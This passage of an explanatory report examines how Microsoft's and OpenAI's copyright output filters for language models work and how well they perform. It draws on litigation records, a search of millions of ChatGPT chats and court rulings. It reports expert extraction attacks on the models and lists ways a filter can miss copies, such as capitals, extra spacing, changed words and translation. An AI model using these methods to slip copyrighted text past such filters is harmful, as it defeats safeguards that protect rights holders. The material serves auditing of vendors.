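Microsoft sells its detector as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that checks the input and output of language models. It also includes the detector in its hosting service for OpenAI's models. The detector has separate versions for prose and code.

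The version for prose accepts text of 110 characters (about 18 words) to 10,000 characters and returns yes or no. Microsoft does not state how much of the text must match. The detector does not mark the matching passage, so a rewriting system like BloomScrub could not use it to find the words to change.

The code version returns more information, including the licence and the addresses of matching projects. But its index ended in April 2023, so it could not detect code published later.

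By default, Microsoft's service holds back streamed text until it has checked it. Operators who want a faster display can choose a mode that shows the text immediately, for which Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters. By then the user may have read about 170 copied words. Microsoft normally promises to defend customers against copyright claims over its models' output, but warns that this promise may not cover text that the detector flags late.

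### OpenAI's filter

The main public description of OpenAI's filter is in the company's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the authors' case on 4 September. In it, OpenAI confirms earlier press reports that the filter is a Bloom filter. The company describes it as a "fail-safe" behind three other measures: removing duplicates from the training data, adjusting the training process, and training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

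The filter holds only a subset of the training data. OpenAI calls it infeasible to compare every answer with the hundreds of billions or trillions of words in its training sets. The comparison is probably expensive rather than impossible, since a Bloom filter with a trillion entries and a 1% false-positive rate would take about 1.2 terabytes by the formula given earlier. Such a filter would also block many ordinary phrases, which is a better reason for a shorter list.

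OpenAI chose the entries by running internal tests to find the sequences that its models were more likely to repeat. Ippolito and colleagues had used repetition in the training data as a substitute for such tests. Testing the model directly should give a more accurate list, but only for the prompts that the testers try. The tests can miss a passage that the model repeats only after other prompts, and the filter will then let it through.

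If OpenAI draws the list only from training data, as the brief describes, it also omits articles published after that data was collected, which ChatGPT can fetch from the web and use in its answers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation argued in October 2026 that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not.

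OpenAI states that the filter screens outputs "as they are generated", so it seems to act before the answer is complete. It might forbid individual tokens, as MemFree does, or let the model write a matching passage and then cut the answer off. The public record does not show which, and it does not give the length of the stored sequences or describe any normalisation.

Outside researchers have encountered such filters but have not been able to inspect them. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) measured copying by GPT and Claude models when they were asked to continue news articles. It excluded articles for which a model refused or an output filter blocked the text, so its measurements cover only text that the filters let through and don't show how often the filters worked.

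### Project Giraffe

In February 2026, in a dispute over evidence, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to answer questions about Project Giraffe, the internal effort in which it developed its filter (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*).

In March, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million ChatGPT conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced the filter. The judge also found that OpenAI's witness on the subject was "not sufficiently or properly prepared", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks the copyright cases. The judge postponed a decision on penalties and had the witness questioned again in April.

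In July, the publishers filed a motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that accuses OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not search its data for their articles when it had already done so. OpenAI disputes the accusation. It had told the court that the Giraffe analysis was "trying to answer a different question", though a closely related one.

The public version of the motion is heavily redacted, including most of the passage on how the filter works. The visible text gives the publishers' reading of the evidence, but parts of it fit OpenAI's own description. The publishers say that OpenAI began the work in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and built tools to find their articles in its training data. They say it then narrowed the resulting collections to the *New York Times* text that its models were likely to repeat. This resembles how OpenAI says it filled the filter,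 though the visible text does not confirm that these collections went into it.

Part of the dispute arises from how a Bloom filter works. It does not record the source of its entries, so it could not by itself have found all the *New York Times* articles in a set of chats. But the publishers also describe separate search tools and datasets of tens of millions of chats, which might have made this possible.

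PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled on the motion by early September. OpenAI's page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* has a timeline that runs to the end of October and lists no ruling on the motion either.

### The search of 20 million chats

OpenAI's main evidence that its safeguards work is a search of real conversations. Experts looked for text from the works in dispute in a sample of 20 million chats, which the court had ordered OpenAI to give the publishers with personal details removed.

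| Who searched | Works | Conversations | Copies found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | Books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side | Books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

The news figures come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a second brief with the same title, filed in the publishers' case. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the count of 24 in a further brief on 23 October. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates for their clients' articles, from 0.000002% for The Intercept to 0.00011% for *The New York Times* and the Daily News group.

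These rates are very low. The news figure is about one conversation in 830,000, although at that rate a service with a billion conversations a day would still produce about 1,200 copies daily. The copies were also short. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. For news, the longest exact copies that OpenAI mentions had 29 and 43 words.

Another of OpenAI's figures looks wrong. The brief states that no book passage made up more than 0.017% of the work it came from. For a 122-word passage, the book would need to have at least about 718,000 words, but *A Game of Thrones* has about 306,000 by the brief's own figures. The percentage may be a mistake, or the passage may come from an unusually long work such as a collection.

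The search results depend on what counted as a copy. The news count covers only "verbatim" text, while the book count includes "near-verbatim" text. OpenAI doesn't define "near-verbatim" or give a minimum length where it reports the results, but refers to a separate statement of facts. An article with one word in every ten changed might not be among the 24, even though exact filters tend to miss such copies.

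The publishers do use a detailed definition to show that OpenAI had copied a particular article into its data. *The New York Times* and the Daily News group first remove quotations and all characters other than letters. They then require the copy to contain 80% of the article's three-word sequences and to share at least one run of 16 words with it. These thresholds, reported by PPC Land, apply to stored copies of articles and not to chats. A similar rule with a shorter minimum run would make the search of the chats easier to interpret.

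### Whether the filter explains the low rate

The low rate does not show how much the filter contributes, because few people ask ChatGPT to recite an old news article and the models are trained to refuse when someone does. OpenAI attributes the rate to all four of its measures together.

The 88 million chats from before the filter allow a rough comparison. They consist of sets of 78 million and 10 million. With the 20 million sample, they make 108 million, so the authors' side almost certainly searched all three sets. It found 31 copies of book passages. Even if all 31 came from the older chats, the rate there would be 0.000035%, half the rate OpenAI's expert found in the newer sample.

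On these numbers, copying was no more common before the filter than after it. However, the two sides may have counted copies differently, and the models and their users changed over time. The 20 million sample may also contain some unfiltered chats. The publishers first asked for a larger set covering December 2022 to November 2024, starting the day after ChatGPT's release, and the sample may cover the same months. A proper test would apply one definition to both sets and compare similar requests.

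The short copies do not show whether a filter was in use either. A filter that cuts off an answer once it recognises a passage would leave fragments of a few dozen words, much like those in the search. But a model without a filter would produce similar fragments when a user asks for a famous opening line.

The publishers object to the sample, saying that OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the chats originally selected and that the replacements contain too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. The loss could hide some copies, but it would change the overall picture only if the missing chats contained far more copies than the rest. For the true number of news copies to be double the 24 reported, the missing tenth would need about nine times as many copies per conversation. This is possible if most copying happens when ChatGPT fetches a page, so the publishers' second objection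 matters more than the first.

Redactions are another problem. OpenAI first delivered the chats with 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per conversation, and the judge called them "unusable". A later version had fewer, but the publishers say it still hides many names and web addresses. A hidden name in the middle of a copied sentence splits the match in two, just as a substituted word does, so a search for exact text could miss the sentence.

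Deliberate attempts to extract text produced more. OpenAI's expert used over 9,400 prompts on 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their text on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models and settings that the public cannot use, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. In the case brought by authors, an expert extracted 1,899 consecutive words from one novel. An active filter that contained that passage would have prevented this. OpenAI's account does not make clear whether the filter was on in any of these tests.

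The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs reject OpenAI's conclusion and argue in their own brief that the models do reproduce their copyrighted material to users.

### What judges have said

Filters have played a part in two American rulings on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. One was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, in which Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between its model, Claude, and the public to keep infringing text from reaching users. He compared this to the limits Google placed on how much of a scanned book its search engine would display. The authors suing Anthropic had not claimed that Claude gave anyone a copy of their books, and Judge Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if it had.

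The ruling therefore gives companies a reason to run a filter, but it is not evidence that Anthropic's filter works. Nobody in the case disputed that it did, so the court did not need to test it.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests in which even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can run them without a filter, and a filter in Meta's own products would not have resolved the plaintiffs' complaint. The finding applies only to the plaintiffs' books. As described earlier, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a Llama model.

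OpenAI now makes a similar argument about quantity. It compares the small share of text that the publishers' experts extracted with the 16% that experts had recovered from Google's book search. An appeals court still found the book search to be fair use. Rijo reports that the New York court had not decided the case as of 2 November 2026. In their September brief, the publishers did not ask for a decision on OpenAI's outputs, because they consider that question premature until the court rules on sanctions.

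### Questions for a vendor

None of the four companies publishes enough for a customer to work out what its filter would miss. An organisation that plans to depend on one should ask the vendor these questions:

1. Which texts does the filter cover? The vendor should explain how it chose them, how often it updates the list, and whether a publisher can add its own works. It should also say whether the filter checks text that the product fetches from the web.
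2. How long must a match be, and in what unit? "About 150 characters" means something only if the customer also knows whether the filter stores a sequence from every position in the text. If it stores separate blocks, a copy of nearly twice that length can get through.
3. What differences does the filter ignore? The customer can test this with a passage that the vendor confirms is on the list, by asking for it in capitals, with extra spaces, with one word changed in every sentence and in translation.
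4. What happens after a match? The software may change one word, stop the answer, hide it, rewrite it or add a citation. The customer should ask how much of the passage is already on the screen by then, and whether the same filter runs for every model and for software that uses the API.
5. How many near copies remain? A useful audit would run the same prompts with the filter on and off, state its definition of a near copy and have people check a sample of the results. It would also report how often the filter interfered with answers that copied nothing.
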